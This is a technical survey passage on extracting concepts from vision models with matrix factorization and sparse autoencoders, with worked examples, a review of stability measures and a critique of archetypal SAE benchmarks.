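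To find the concepts in a new image, CRAFT keeps D fixed and solves for the nonnegative codes that best reproduce the image's activation. The "recursive" step is for concepts that are hard to interpret. The analyst takes the 10% of crops with the highest codes for such a concept and factorizes their activations at an earlier layer.

In one case, a ResNet-50 labeled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski pants, both common in pictures of people shoveling. Fel and colleagues also tested whether CRAFT's explanations helped people predict a model's decisions on new images. On a task with huskies and wolves, people with CRAFT explanations were 1.53 times as accurate as people without any, compared with 1.34 times for the best saliency method. On a task with leaves, CRAFT's lead was small (1.15 to 1.13), and on two species of fox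 its explanations made people less accurate (0.87).

Researchers still use versions of this procedure. To compare models, Kondapaneni and colleagues extract ten concepts per class from evenly spaced crops, using NMF for convolutional networks and semi-NMF for vision transformers. *FACE* (2025) adds a term to the NMF objective and extracts 25 concepts per class from at least 1,000 images. It keeps only correctly classified images, contrary to the guidance in CRAFT's first step. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) builds a new classifier from concepts extracted from image patches with NMF.

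### Crops and tokens

Using a vision transformer's patch tokens as rows of A takes less compute per row than using image crops. DINOv2's base model produces 256 patch tokens in one pass over an image, whereas 16 crops take 16 passes and give one row each if the analyst keeps only the [CLS] token. But a patch token's activation contains different information from a crop's.

The activation of a crop of fur depends only on that fur, whereas the token for the same patch in a whole photograph can also include information from the rest of the animal. A concept found in tokens may therefore have a high code on a patch because of something elsewhere in the image. With crops, the network receives nothing outside the highlighted region. However, a crop is an unusual input, enlarged and without context, so its activation may differ from anything the network computes on a whole image. Crops also discard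 the region's position, which tokens can retain.

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (2026) gives some evidence that this mixing matters. It factorized the patch tokens of a base-size vision transformer and reconstructed them accurately, but the concept maps were spread across the image instead of marking parts of objects. The paper concludes that factorization methods built for convolutional maps do not readily transfer to transformers. The experiment does not support so broad a conclusion, because the method fixes the codes in advance using language and learns only the dictionary. A semi-NMF that learned both might produce sharper maps. Kondapaneni and colleagues avoid the problem by using crops.

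### Where these methods stop scaling

Factorization works well for a small number of concepts from one class. The matrix fits in memory, and a person can look through all 10 or 25 concepts. A dictionary of everything a model represents is much harder to build.

PCA cannot give every concept its own atom if the model has more concepts than dimensions, because its atoms have to be perpendicular. K-means can use any number of clusters, but it assigns each token to only one, so every combination of concepts needs its own cluster. Ten concepts that can each be present or absent give 1,024 combinations.

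NMF and its variants allow combinations of concepts, but their usual solvers work on the whole matrix. The 365 million ImageNet tokens in *Into the Rabbit Hull* would take about 1.1 terabytes at four bytes per number. With 32,000 concepts, Z would have about 12 trillion entries. Ding and colleagues' version of convex NMF also needs the inner product of every pair of tokens. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) name the lack of batch learning as the main reason to prefer sparse autoencoders on large datasets. Online versions of dictionary learning exist, so this is a limit of the common solvers rather than of the problem itself.

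Solving NMF exactly is also NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm does it efficiently in general, and it is difficult even at small sizes. Practical solvers alternate between updating Z and updating D until neither update improves the factorization, so they can stop at a local optimum.

Another option is to factorize each class separately and pool the results. Ten concepts for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give 10,000 atoms, an overcomplete dictionary for a model with 768 dimensions. However, because the factorizations are independent, fur could appear as a slightly different atom for each of dozens of dog breeds. Someone would then have to decide which atoms represent the same concept.

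## Concepts from sparse autoencoders

Like semi-NMF, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) yields a dictionary and nonnegative codes. An SAE trains a small network, the encoder, to compute each token's code directly from its activation, whereas semi-NMF solves an optimization problem for the codes. Training an SAE therefore needs only a few thousand tokens in memory at a time, and coding a new image takes a single pass. However, a one-step encoder may miss the best code that its dictionary allows.

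### One token through an SAE

Let a be the activation of one token. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, trained on CLIP and DINOv2, the SAE computes

h = (a − b)W + c

z = ReLU(h)

â = zD + b

The bias b starts as the mean activation, so the code describes how a token differs from a typical one. The encoder matrix W has one column per latent. A latent's pre-activation is the inner product of its column with a − b, plus the latent's entry in c. ReLU sets negative pre-activations to zero, which gives the code z. The decoder multiplies each atom by its entry in z, sums the results and adds b back.

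Training adjusts W, c, D and b to minimize

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ Σ_k z_k

and leaves the backbone unchanged. The second term is the L1 penalty, and the number λ sets how strongly it counts against the reconstruction error.

Suppose the activation is (2, 1), b is zero, and the SAE has four latents with pre-activations (0.2, 1.5, −0.3, 0.9). A rule that keeps the K = 2 largest values gives the code (0, 1.5, 0, 0.9). If the second atom is (1, 0) and the fourth is (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is

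1.5 × (1, 0) + 0.9 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, 0.72)

and the squared error is 0.04² + 0.28² = 0.08.

### Sparsity rules

ReLU with an L1 penalty would also keep the 0.2, for a code of (0.2, 1.5, 0, 0.9) and a penalty of 2.6λ. During training, the penalty pushes weak codes to zero, but it also shrinks the codes that should be large. If a token contains an atom of length one with strength t, the loss (t − z)² + λz is lowest at z = t − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a strength of 1.5 gets a code of 1.4. The SAE could also lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every code and doubling the length of every atom. To prevent this, Stevens and colleagues rescale the atoms to length one after every update.

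TopK drops the penalty and fixes L0 directly:

z_k = h_k if h_k is among the K largest entries of h, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖a − â‖²

This avoids the shrinkage, and the researcher chooses K instead of searching for a suitable λ. However, a patch of plain sky then gets as many latents as a patch of a crowded street.

BatchTopK keeps the nK largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens. Suppose a second token has pre-activations (2.0, 1.1, 1.0, 0.1). With K = 2, BatchTopK keeps one active latent for the first token (1.5) and three for the second (2.0, 1.1 and 1.0). After training, a fixed threshold usually replaces the ranking, so a token's code does not depend on the rest of the batch.

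JumpReLU learns a threshold θ_k for each latent and penalizes the number of active latents instead of their size:

z_k = h_k if h_k > θ_k, and 0 otherwise

L = ‖a − â‖² + λ‖z‖₀

Here ‖z‖₀ is the token's L0. With every threshold at 1, the example token keeps only the 1.5. With every threshold at 0.5, it also keeps the 0.9. The values it keeps are unchanged. A tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't change L0, so L0 gives no useful gradient, and training uses a smoothed approximation instead.

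A Matryoshka SAE changes the reconstruction term and can use any of these rules. It puts the latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the dictionary, of sizes m₁ < m₂ < …, to reconstruct the activation on their own:

L = Σ_i ‖a − (z_{1..m_i} D_{1..m_i} + b)‖²

plus a penalty if the rule needs one. In the TopK example with prefixes of two and four latents, the first prefix gives (1.5, 0), with an error of 1.25. All four latents give an error of 0.08, so the loss is 1.33. The latents at the front count in every term, which favors concepts that help with many tokens, and the later latents add detail.

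Archetypal SAEs, the subject of the next section, constrain the atoms rather than the codes.

### PatchSAE

Lim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Selective Remapping of Visual Concepts During Adaptation*, introduced PatchSAE to study what changes when people adapt CLIP to new tasks. PatchSAE is a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty, trained on the base-size CLIP model with 16-pixel patches. Its input is the residual stream after layer 11 of 12, which has 196 patch tokens and one [CLS] token per image. Its expansion factor, the number of latents per activation dimension, is 64, which gives 64 × 768 = 49,152 latents.

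The same encoder processes each token separately, so one image yields 197 codes. The values of one latent on the 196 patch tokens form a 14 × 14 map, which Lim and colleagues overlay on the photograph as a soft mask. In one example, a latent whose top images show dogs' noses is active on the patch containing the nose.

To describe a whole image, they count the tokens on which a latent's code exceeds a small threshold τ. If z_j[s] is the code of latent s on token j, the image-level activation is

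a[s] = Σ_j 1(z_j[s] > τ)

where 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Summing over the images of a class gives a class-level value. This measure favors concepts that cover a large area. With τ = 0.2, a latent at 0.3 on 50 patches of grass scores 50, and a latent at 5.0 on a single patch with an eye scores 1.

The autoencoder has 49,152 latents, too many to inspect individually, so Lim and colleagues use summary statistics to choose which ones to examine. For each latent, they compute how often it is active, its mean value when active, and its label entropy, −Σ_c p_c log p_c, where p_c is the share of the latent's total activation that comes from ImageNet class c. The entropy is 0 if a single class activates the latent and 0.69 if two classes each account for half of its activation.

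Most latents fell into two large groups. Many of the rarely and weakly active latents with high entropy had no discernible meaning. Interpretable latents were more common among those that were frequently and strongly active. In this group, low entropy tended to indicate a specific class, and high entropy a style that many classes share. One latent responded to the printed word "milk". Another responded to the hen in two pictures of very different style, while separate latents responded to the yellow in one picture and the net in the other.

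These are selected examples, so they show that the SAE finds such concepts but not how common they are among the 49,152. Also, the visual evidence for a concept may lie outside the patches that its map highlights.

### A training run

*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (2024), the preprint of the PatchSAE paper, reports training on 2,621,440 samples from ImageNet. A sample appears to be an image, because the SAE's input has one entry per sample, token and dimension. If so, training took about two passes through the 1.3 million photographs and used about 516 million token activations. Stevens and colleagues trained on 100 million randomly sampled patch activations.

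*Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), an open-source toolkit, uses a third approach, a single pass through ImageNet. Its CLIP model uses 32-pixel patches, so each image has only 50 tokens and the pass yields about 64 million activations in total.

| Setting | Lim and colleagues | Stevens and colleagues | Joseph and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | CLIP base, 16-pixel patches | CLIP and DINOv2, base | CLIP base, 32-pixel patches, and DINO base |
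| Layers | 11 | 11 | all 12 |
| Tokens | patches and [CLS] | patches | patches, [CLS] or both |
| Activations in training | about 516 million | 100 million | about 64 million (CLIP, all tokens) |
| Latents | 49,152 | 24,576 | 49,152 |
| Sparsity rule | ReLU with L1 | ReLU with L1 | ReLU with L1, or TopK with K = 64 or 128 |

Stevens and colleagues then normalize the activations by subtracting the mean and scaling each vector to length one. This keeps long outlier tokens from dominating the squared error, and it keeps the effect of λ from depending on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubled in length, the squared error would grow fourfold but the L1 penalty would only double, so the same λ would produce a less sparse code. A λ from one paper therefore cannot simply be reused on another model.

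In all three recipes, the learning rate rises gradually over the first 200 to 500 steps. Stevens and colleagues process 16,384 activations per step, so their run takes about 6,100 steps. They tried three values of λ and three learning rates and picked the combination by looking at the resulting features. This is practical, but the choice is hard to reproduce and favors dictionaries that look good on a quick inspection.

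The preprint by Lim and colleagues shows what λ does in SAEs with 65,536 latents, trained on the [CLS] token of the large CLIP model:

| λ | Mean squared error | L0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0000 | 17,571 |
| 0.00008 | 0.0026 | 29.5 |
| 0.0008 | 0.0069 | 5.6 |

Without a penalty, the reconstruction is almost perfect, but the code is useless for interpretation. PatchSAE uses the middle penalty value. When trained on all tokens of the base model, it has an L0 of about 149.

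Training these autoencoders takes little computation compared with training a backbone. PatchSAE has about 75 million weights in its encoder and decoder. By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, its training takes about 2.3 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 40 minutes on a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second. Running CLIP on the images and moving the activations add to that time. Storage can be the larger obstacle. Stevens and colleagues write every patch activation to disk as 32-bit numbers, which takes almost 0.8 terabytes for ImageNet at 196 patches per image.

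### Open tools and weights

Researchers can often study concepts with SAEs that have already been trained. Prisma includes more than 80 sets of trained weights, covering every layer of its CLIP and DINO models, and some transcoders, which reproduce a block's output from its input. It also gives access to the activations of more than 75 vision and video transformers and can train ReLU, TopK, JumpReLU and gated SAEs. Stevens and colleagues' code, saev, works with any vision transformer and includes browser demonstrations where users select patches and see other images that activate the same latents. The project's website uses the name SAE-V, which is also the name of an unrelated method for multimodal language models.

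The published weights vary widely in quality, so the evaluation tables are worth checking before choosing a set. Prisma's ReLU SAE for all CLIP tokens after the last layer captures 98.4 percent of the variance, but with 1,405 active latents per token. The activation has only 768 dimensions, and any 768 independent atoms can reproduce it exactly if the weights may have either sign. Capturing most of the variance with that many latents is therefore no evidence that the atoms are meaningful. The SAE for patch tokens one layer earlier uses only 89 latents per token and captures 72 percent of the variance.

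Joseph and colleagues conclude that CLIP needs 500 or more active latents per patch, far more than the 12 to 74 per token for the small version of the language model GPT-2. They suggest that images may be denser in information than text, or that training methods borrowed from language models may not suit vision. They also note that CLIP has to fit a whole image into about 50 tokens, while GPT-2 handles up to 1,024. Still, PatchSAE's L0 of 149 shows that the number depends heavily on λ, the backbone and the accepted reconstruction error. Prisma's TopK SAEs with K = 64 and 128 still contained polysemantic latents, which the team takes as a sign that K should be higher.

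On the [CLS] token after the last layer, Prisma's TopK SAE captures 84 percent of the variance with 64 latents, while its ReLU SAE captures 65 percent with 386. However, the ReLU training run may have gone badly, because its sparsity penalty λ was only 10⁻⁸ and a nearly unpenalized SAE should reconstruct well.

Another check is to replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how the model's loss changes. Joseph and colleagues found that this sometimes lowered the loss, and suggest that the SAE removes noise. In CLIP, the largest improvement among the TopK SAEs for [CLS] tokens was from 6.762 to 6.758. Guessing uniformly among 1,000 classes gives a loss of log 1,000 = 6.908, so even without an SAE the model barely beats guessing on this measure, probably because the calculation omits CLIP's temperature. The improvement in DINO was also small, from 1.885 to 1.869 at best,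 but its loss is on a normal scale.

### Dead latents

A latent is dead if it never or almost never activates. If its pre-activation is negative for every token, its code is always zero and the reconstruction loss has no gradient with respect to its encoder column or its atom. The latent then usually stays dead for the rest of training. A latent for a rare object can look dead in a small sample, so researchers have to count activations over many tokens.

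One remedy for dead latents is resampling, which gives them new weights based on tokens that the SAE reconstructs poorly. Another is ghost gradients, an additional loss that trains the dead latents to predict the error left by the active ones. Lim and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues both used them. Prisma also starts each encoder column as a copy of the corresponding atom, so every latent initially responds to its own direction.

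These measures do not always work. In Prisma's ReLU SAE for the [CLS] token after the second layer, 97 percent of the 49,152 latents were dead, leaving about 1,400. The token has had only two layers to gather information and probably differs little between images, so there may be few patterns to find. After the last layer, hardly any latents for this token were dead. A dictionary can therefore contain far fewer concepts than it has latents.

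### Splitting, absorption and merging

An SAE with low reconstruction error and no dead latents can still divide concepts in misleading ways, because training rewards sparse codes and the sparsest code does not always match how people would describe the image.

Splitting happens when several latents share one concept. A small dictionary may have one latent for flowers, while a larger one may have separate latents for red flowers, yellow flowers and flowers seen from the side. Each narrow latent fits its own tokens better than the general one did, and still only one latent has to be active. In the comparison by Lim and colleagues, raising the expansion factor from 32 to 128 lowered L0 from 35.7 to 28.4 and the error from 0.0028 to 0.0025. More specialized latents would be expected to have this effect, but other changes could produce the same numbers. Splitting can be useful to someone who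 wants finer concepts, but it makes the number of latents for a concept depend on the size of the dictionary, so that number is weak evidence about the backbone.

Absorption leaves gaps in the latent for a general concept. Suppose the backbone represents "dog" as a direction g and "Dalmatian" as a perpendicular direction s, both of length one. A Dalmatian's token is g + s, because every Dalmatian is a dog. The natural code uses two latents with a value of 1 each, so L0 is 2 and the L1 penalty is 2λ. If the Dalmatian atom is (g + s)/√2 instead of s, a single latent with a value of 1.41 reconstructs the token perfectly, with an L0 of 1 and a penalty of 1.41λ. Training favors this sparser solution, in which the "dog" latent is inactive on Dalmatians. The latent's top images still all show dogs, so a person would label it "dog" and have no reason to suspect a gap. Anyone who used it to find dogs,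 or to remove the concept from the model's activations, would miss the Dalmatians.

The same arithmetic applies to merging. If two concepts always occur together, such as rails and the gravel beneath them, representing the pair with one atom is sparser than using two, and the data contain no token from which the SAE could learn that they are separate. If rails sometimes appear alone, the merged atom can reconstruct only half of the squared length of those tokens, so reducing the error favors separate atoms. A large dictionary can also have one latent for rails, one for gravel and one for the combination. The first two may then be inactive whenever both concepts are present.

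TopK and JumpReLU do not remove these incentives, because they too favor codes with fewer active latents. A Matryoshka loss discourages absorption. If the first prefix contains a "dog" latent but no "Dalmatian" latent, leaving "dog" inactive means the whole token g + s is unexplained in that prefix, with a squared error of 2. Activating it lowers the error to 1. The loss therefore favors an early "dog" latent that activates for every breed, at least as long as more specific latents stay out of the first prefix.

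### Concepts at several levels

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose *SAE++*, a design that builds the relation between general and specific concepts into the architecture. They argue that Matryoshka SAEs have a weakness because they reuse the same early latents in every prefix. If an early atom captures something meaningless that happens to reduce the error, it appears at every level. They prove a version of this claim for an idealized linear model with perpendicular atoms, but the proof doesn't show how much the problem matters in actual training.

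SAE++ has two SAEs. The lower one codes activations in the ordinary way. The upper one takes the atoms of the lower SAE as its training data, since each atom is a vector in the same space as the activations. If d_j is one of the n lower atoms, d̂_j its reconstruction by the upper SAE and u_j its upper-level code, the full loss is

L = L_lower + α (1/n) Σ_j ( ‖d_j − d̂_j‖² + λ₂ Σ_k u_jk )

where L_lower is the ordinary SAE loss averaged over tokens. Each lower concept belongs to the upper concept with the largest entry in u_j. In one example, "truck" and "jeep" both belong to "vehicle". The two SAEs train together, so the upper loss also moves the lower atoms.

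Zhao and colleagues tested SAE++ on three multimodal language models, which combine a vision transformer with a language model. They used activations from the vision transformer for Qwen3-VL and Gemma-3, and from a layer of the language model for LLaVA. In a run on Qwen3-VL, the lower SAE had 20,000 latents and an L0 of 6, and each atom had an upper-level L0 of 2. After 500 million tokens, the lower SAE captured 99.5 percent of the variance.

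The researchers score each group of lower concepts by the average cosine similarity between its members. They represent each concept by an average of image embeddings from a separate vision model, weighted by the concept's activations. SAE++ had the highest mean score in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. On ImageNet with Qwen3-VL, it scored 0.78, compared with 0.64 for the next-best method and 0.58 for a Matryoshka SAE.

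Most of the other methods have no built-in groups, so Zhao and colleagues had to construct them from latents that were active together. When they instead clustered every method's atoms in the same way, SAE++ still led with 0.70, but the Matryoshka SAE dropped to 0.18 and JumpReLU came second with 0.57. The ranking of the other methods therefore depends heavily on the grouping method. Clustering an ordinary SAE's atoms after training, without an upper SAE, also gave 0.70, so the upper SAE adds about 0.08 over this much simpler procedure.

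The score also does not penalize duplicates, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Four latents that split the concept "truck" between them would form a nearly perfect group. The upper loss could even encourage such near-copies, because it rewards lower atoms that are easy to reconstruct from a few shared directions. The groups with at least two members covered 56.5 percent of the dictionary, with a median size of four and a maximum of 763.

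The groups did help change what Qwen3-VL wrote about an image. Zhao and colleagues raised or lowered all the lower latents in a group for ten concepts, using 100 images per concept, and had four language models judge the resulting descriptions. Raising a group inserted its concept in 71 percent of cases, compared with 60 percent for the best single latent and 41 percent for the matching Matryoshka group. Suppression succeeded less often, in 40, 34 and 24 percent of cases respectively. If the lower SAE had split these concepts across several latents, a group would be expected to work better than the best single latent, because changing one latent leaves the others in place.

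## Stability of the dictionary and the geometry of concepts

SAE training starts from random weights and processes the activations in random order, so two runs on the same activations can give different dictionaries. If they do, a researcher who finds a concept for rabbit ears in one run cannot tell whether it reflects the backbone or only that run. Fel and colleagues address this problem in *Archetypal SAE*. In one example, the second most important concept for the class "rabbit" had no real counterpart in another run, where its match had a cosine similarity of only 0.58.

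### Matching two dictionaries

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so atom 17 in one run may correspond to atom 1,204 in the next. A comparison therefore has to pair the atoms first. For two dictionaries D and D′ with k atoms of length one, the stability score is

Stability(D, D′) = max_π (1/k) Σ_i ⟨D_i, D′_π(i)⟩

where π ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The inner product of two vectors of length one is their cosine similarity, so the score is the mean cosine under the best pairing. The Hungarian algorithm finds this pairing without trying every possibility.

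Suppose two dictionaries have atoms in the same plane, the first at 0 and 40 degrees and the second at 30 and 80 degrees. Pairing 0 with 30 and 40 with 80 gives cosines of 0.87 and 0.77, so the stability, which is their mean, is 0.82. Pairing the closest atoms first would match 40 with 30 (0.98) and leave 0 with 80 (0.17), for a mean of 0.58. A looser measure matches each atom in the first dictionary with its nearest neighbor in the second, even if two atoms share a neighbor, and gives 0.93 here.

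Fel and colleagues trained dictionaries of 2,000 concepts on DINOv2 and compared runs that differed only in the random seed:

| Method | Stability | R² | Distance from data | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU SAE with L1 | 0.710 | 0.839 | 0.451 | 86.8 |
| TopK SAE | 0.542 | 0.895 | 0.551 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.539 | 0.899 | 0.551 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.925 | 0.674 | 0.430 | 5.4 |
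| Convex NMF | 0.933 | 0.555 | 0.087 | 6.7 |
| Relaxed archetypal SAE | 0.927 | 0.893 | 0.060 | 5.9 |

The distance from data is one minus the average cosine between an atom and the real activation closest to it. The stable rank measures how evenly the atoms spread over different directions.

The ordinary SAEs reconstruct the activations well but are less stable. Semi-NMF and convex NMF are highly stable but reconstruct poorly. The relaxed archetypal SAE, Fel and colleagues' own method, scores high on both.

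### What a mean score can hide

A mean stability near 0.5 does not by itself show how many concepts recur in the next run. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a first approximation, that half recur and the other half are new. That would be true if half of the pairs had a cosine of 1 and the rest had a cosine of 0.08, which gives a mean of 0.54. But the mean would also be 0.54 if every pair had a cosine of 0.54, an angle of 57 degrees, and then arguably none of the concepts would recur.

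A cosine of 0.54 is still much higher than chance. Among 2,000 random, evenly spread directions in 768 dimensions, the closest to a given atom typically has a cosine of only about 0.12. The two runs therefore find related atoms, but the score does not show how the similarity varies across atoms.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how often individual SAE atoms recur across training runs on a language model. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 that differed only in their seeds. For each atom in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, an atom had a match in about 75% of the other SAEs, but few atoms were close to this average. Many recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group recurred in almost none.

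The unstable atoms mattered less for reconstruction. They were active on 0.18 percent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 percent for the stable ones. To allow for this difference, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones, and removing the unstable atoms still degraded reconstruction less.

However, the unstable atoms together covered much the same subspace in each run, even though their individual directions differed, so they were not simply noise. In a plane, for example, one run might find atoms at 0 and 90 degrees and another at 45 and 135 degrees. Each atom's closest match in the other run would have a cosine of only 0.71, but both runs would have found the same plane. A researcher could then trust that the backbone uses this plane without trusting any single atom in it. Vision SAEs may behave differently, and checking would require counting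 recurring atoms in the same way over many runs on a vision transformer.

### Atoms built from activations

In an ordinary SAE, an atom can point anywhere. Fel and colleagues trace part of the instability to the way training updates the dictionary. For the squared error ‖A − ZD‖², a gradient step moves D in proportion to

ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The first term pulls the atoms toward combinations of real activations. The second depends on the current dictionary, and therefore on its random starting point. Fel and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that the second term can dominate and carry atoms away from the data, but they do not test this directly.

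Their remedy uses an idea from archetypal analysis, a 1994 statistical method that describes data as mixtures of extreme examples. As in convex NMF, every atom must be a weighted average of activations, D = WA, so it lies in their convex hull. Because the SAE's codes Z are also nonnegative, every reconstruction ZD = (ZW)A is a nonnegative combination of real activations.

With 2,000 atoms and 250 million tokens, W would have 500 billion entries, too many to train. Fel and colleagues therefore replace A with a matrix C of 32,000 K-means centroids, which reduces W to 64 million entries. They compute C once and keep it fixed during training.

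Centroids are averages, so they miss the extreme points of the data, and atoms made only from centroids cannot reach those points either. The relaxed version adds a small correction to each atom:

D = WC + Λ, with ‖Λ_i‖ ≤ δ for every atom i

If the centroids are the tokens (2, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 3) from the matrix factorization example, the constraint D = WC excludes the two axes, which represent pure stripes and pure grass. With δ = 1, the correction (0, −1) moves the atom (2, 1) to (2, 0), and the correction (−1, 0) moves (1, 3) to (0, 3), so atoms can lie on both axes. A larger δ gives the SAE more freedom to reconstruct the data but ties its atoms less closely to the centroids.

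Fel and colleagues also prove a bound on how far apart two archetypal dictionaries without the correction can be. If the datasets A and A′ differ by at most ε, then

‖D − D′‖ ≤ √k·ε + 2√k·min(‖A‖, ‖A′‖)

For two runs on identical data, ε is zero and the second term of the bound remains. That term is at least as large as the greatest possible distance between two dictionaries inside the hull, so the bound gives no reason to expect the runs to agree, and evidence for stability has to come from experiments.

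### The shared starting point

The published pseudocode for the archetypal SAE initializes W to the identity matrix and Λ to zero, so each atom starts as the centroid with the same index. If two runs use the same centroids, their dictionaries are identical before training and the stability score is 1. The encoder weights and the order of the data can still differ, but they affect the dictionary only through the training updates.

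*Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) argues that this shared start accounts for the reported stability. It distinguishes stability, in which runs agree at the end of training, from stabilization, in which runs that start from different dictionaries converge on a common one. Only stabilization is evidence that the data determine the result, because fixing the seed and data order makes even an ordinary SAE perfectly reproducible.

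An experiment on Pythia-160m, a small language model, measured stability as the average cosine distance from each atom to its nearest neighbor in a second run. Archetypal SAEs that shared their starting centroids stayed at a distance of zero throughout. With different random starting weights, archetypal SAEs were still about 0.35 apart after 50 million tokens, while ordinary TopK SAEs reached about 0.17. The archetypal constraint slowed convergence in this experiment.

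The experiment used a different kind of model and far less training than Fel and colleagues' study, which covered about 250 million DINOv2 tokens per epoch for 50 epochs. The constraint might still help in that setting, but the score of 0.927 is not evidence that it does, because the runs did not start from independent dictionaries. Stability scores for semi-NMF need the same caution if its runs start from a shared K-means solution, as they do in the original algorithm when the clustering is fixed.

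Brzozowski and Chung raise a separate objection to cosine similarity. Suppose two atoms are (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8, although they differ only in the second coordinate, where their signs are opposite. Subtracting their mean, (3, 0), changes the cosine to −1. Activations whose mean lies far from the origin can therefore make unrelated atoms look similar.

For DINOv2, the average cosine between pairs of centroids was 0.298 and fell to about zero after centering. *Archetypal SAE* describes standardizing each coordinate, which would remove this offset, but Brzozowski and Chung's audit found that neither the public notebook nor the software library does this. An offset of this size could inflate the stability scores of atoms built from centroids, but it is too small to explain a score of 0.927 by itself. The identical starting dictionaries are more likely to be the main cause.

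A fixed set of centroids can still be useful because it gives different users a common starting point and keeps atoms close to activations that the backbone produces. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the atoms of several independent SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the atoms that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed GPT-2's activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE.

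### Benchmarks with known targets

Fel and colleagues also tested whether archetypal SAEs find better concepts, which is a separate question from whether they find the same ones each time. Their plausibility benchmark uses the weights of a trained classifier as targets. If v_i is the classifier's vector for class i, the score is

Plausibility = (1/c) Σ_i max_j ⟨v_i, D_j⟩

where c is the number of classes. A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains an atom along every class vector. With 32,000 atoms, the results were:

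| Backbone | TopK SAE | Archetypal SAE | Relaxed archetypal SAE, δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 0.168 | 0.400 | 0.558 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.313 | 0.613 | 0.621 |
| Supervised ViT | 0.294 | 0.372 | 0.501 |

ConvNeXt and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks. The advantage did not hold in every case. On ConvNeXt with only 512 atoms, the relaxed version with δ = 1 scored 0.117, while the TopK SAE scored 0.168.

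A good dictionary can have a low plausibility score. Suppose a classifier recognizes cars by adding "wheel" and "windshield", two perpendicular concepts of equal weight. A dictionary with an atom for each would describe the classifier perfectly, but each atom's cosine with the class vector would be only about 0.71. With ten such concepts, each cosine would be about 0.32.

The benchmark may also favor atoms built from centroids. Supervised training tends to move the activations of a class toward its class vector, so the average of those activations may point roughly toward that vector before any SAE training. Scoring the untrained centroids would show how much SAE training adds.

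The other benchmark, which Fel and colleagues call soft identifiability, uses collages. They made pictures of objects such as gems, birds and cocktails with an image generator and assembled them into twelve datasets. Each dataset has 9 to 20 different objects, and each collage shows four of them. Each dataset has 2,000 collages for training and another 2,000 for testing. The backbone's pooled activation gives one vector per collage, and the dictionary has as many atoms as the dataset has objects.

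If y_j is 1 when object j is present and 0 otherwise, the accuracy for that object is

Accuracy_j = max over i and λ of P( 1(z_i > λ) = y_j )

Each score is the highest accuracy that any single concept can reach as a detector for the object, at its best threshold. On DINOv2, the archetypal SAE averaged 0.948 and its relaxed version 0.945, compared with 0.830 for Semi-NMF, 0.814 for the TopK SAE and 0.768 for K-means. The archetypal methods also ranked above the rest on the other three backbones.

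A detector that always answers "absent" provides a baseline for these accuracies. When each collage contains four of c possible objects, this detector is right with probability 1 − 4/c, which is 0.56 for 9 objects and 0.80 for 20. The ordinary methods may therefore be only modestly better than this baseline, while the archetypal SAEs clearly detect most of the objects.

This test provides better evidence for the archetypal constraint than the stability score does, because its targets do not depend on another run of the same method. But it is much easier than analyzing photographs, because the number of concepts is known in advance, the dictionary is not overcomplete, and each object is a separate picture. A method that does well on it could still split or merge concepts when the dictionary has thousands of entries.

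### The linear representation hypothesis

SAEs assume a particular geometry, known as the linear representation hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, an activation a with d coordinates is a sparse sum of nearly perpendicular directions:

a = zD

with far more atoms than dimensions, at most K nonzero entries in z, and |⟨D_i, D_j⟩| ≤ ε for every pair of different atoms of length one. The largest of these absolute inner products is the dictionary's coherence.

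The condition on the angles keeps concepts readable. The inner product of the activation with atom 1 is

⟨a, D_1⟩ = z_1 + Σ_{j≠1} z_j ⟨D_j, D_1⟩

The sum is interference from the other active concepts. If eight concepts are active at strength 1 and ε is 0.066, the other seven can change the reading by at most 0.46. They usually change it much less, because positive and negative overlaps partly cancel.

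The value 0.066 comes from *Into the Rabbit Hull*, in which Fel and colleagues used numerical optimization to spread 32,000 directions as far apart as possible in 768 dimensions. The calculation took six hours on one graphics processor. They compared DINOv2's concepts with this ideal arrangement, called a Grassmannian frame.

### The geometry of 32,000 concepts

The concepts came from an archetypal SAE trained on the base-size DINOv2 with registers. The SAE built its 32,000 atoms from 128,000 K-means centroids and used BatchTopK with an average of eight active concepts per token. After 50 epochs, it explained more than 88 percent of the variance.

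The atoms were spread very unevenly. Most pairs were only weakly correlated, but some atoms formed tight clusters, and strong overlaps were more common than in the Grassmannian frame or a set of random directions. Much of the dictionary was concentrated in relatively few dimensions.

Some of this clustering reflected what the concepts are used for. Fel and colleagues selected the 100 concepts that contributed most to a linear readout for each task (classification, segmentation and depth estimation). Concepts selected for the same task were more similar to each other than concepts drawn at random from the dictionary. The segmentation concepts, which mostly follow object outlines, formed an especially compact group.

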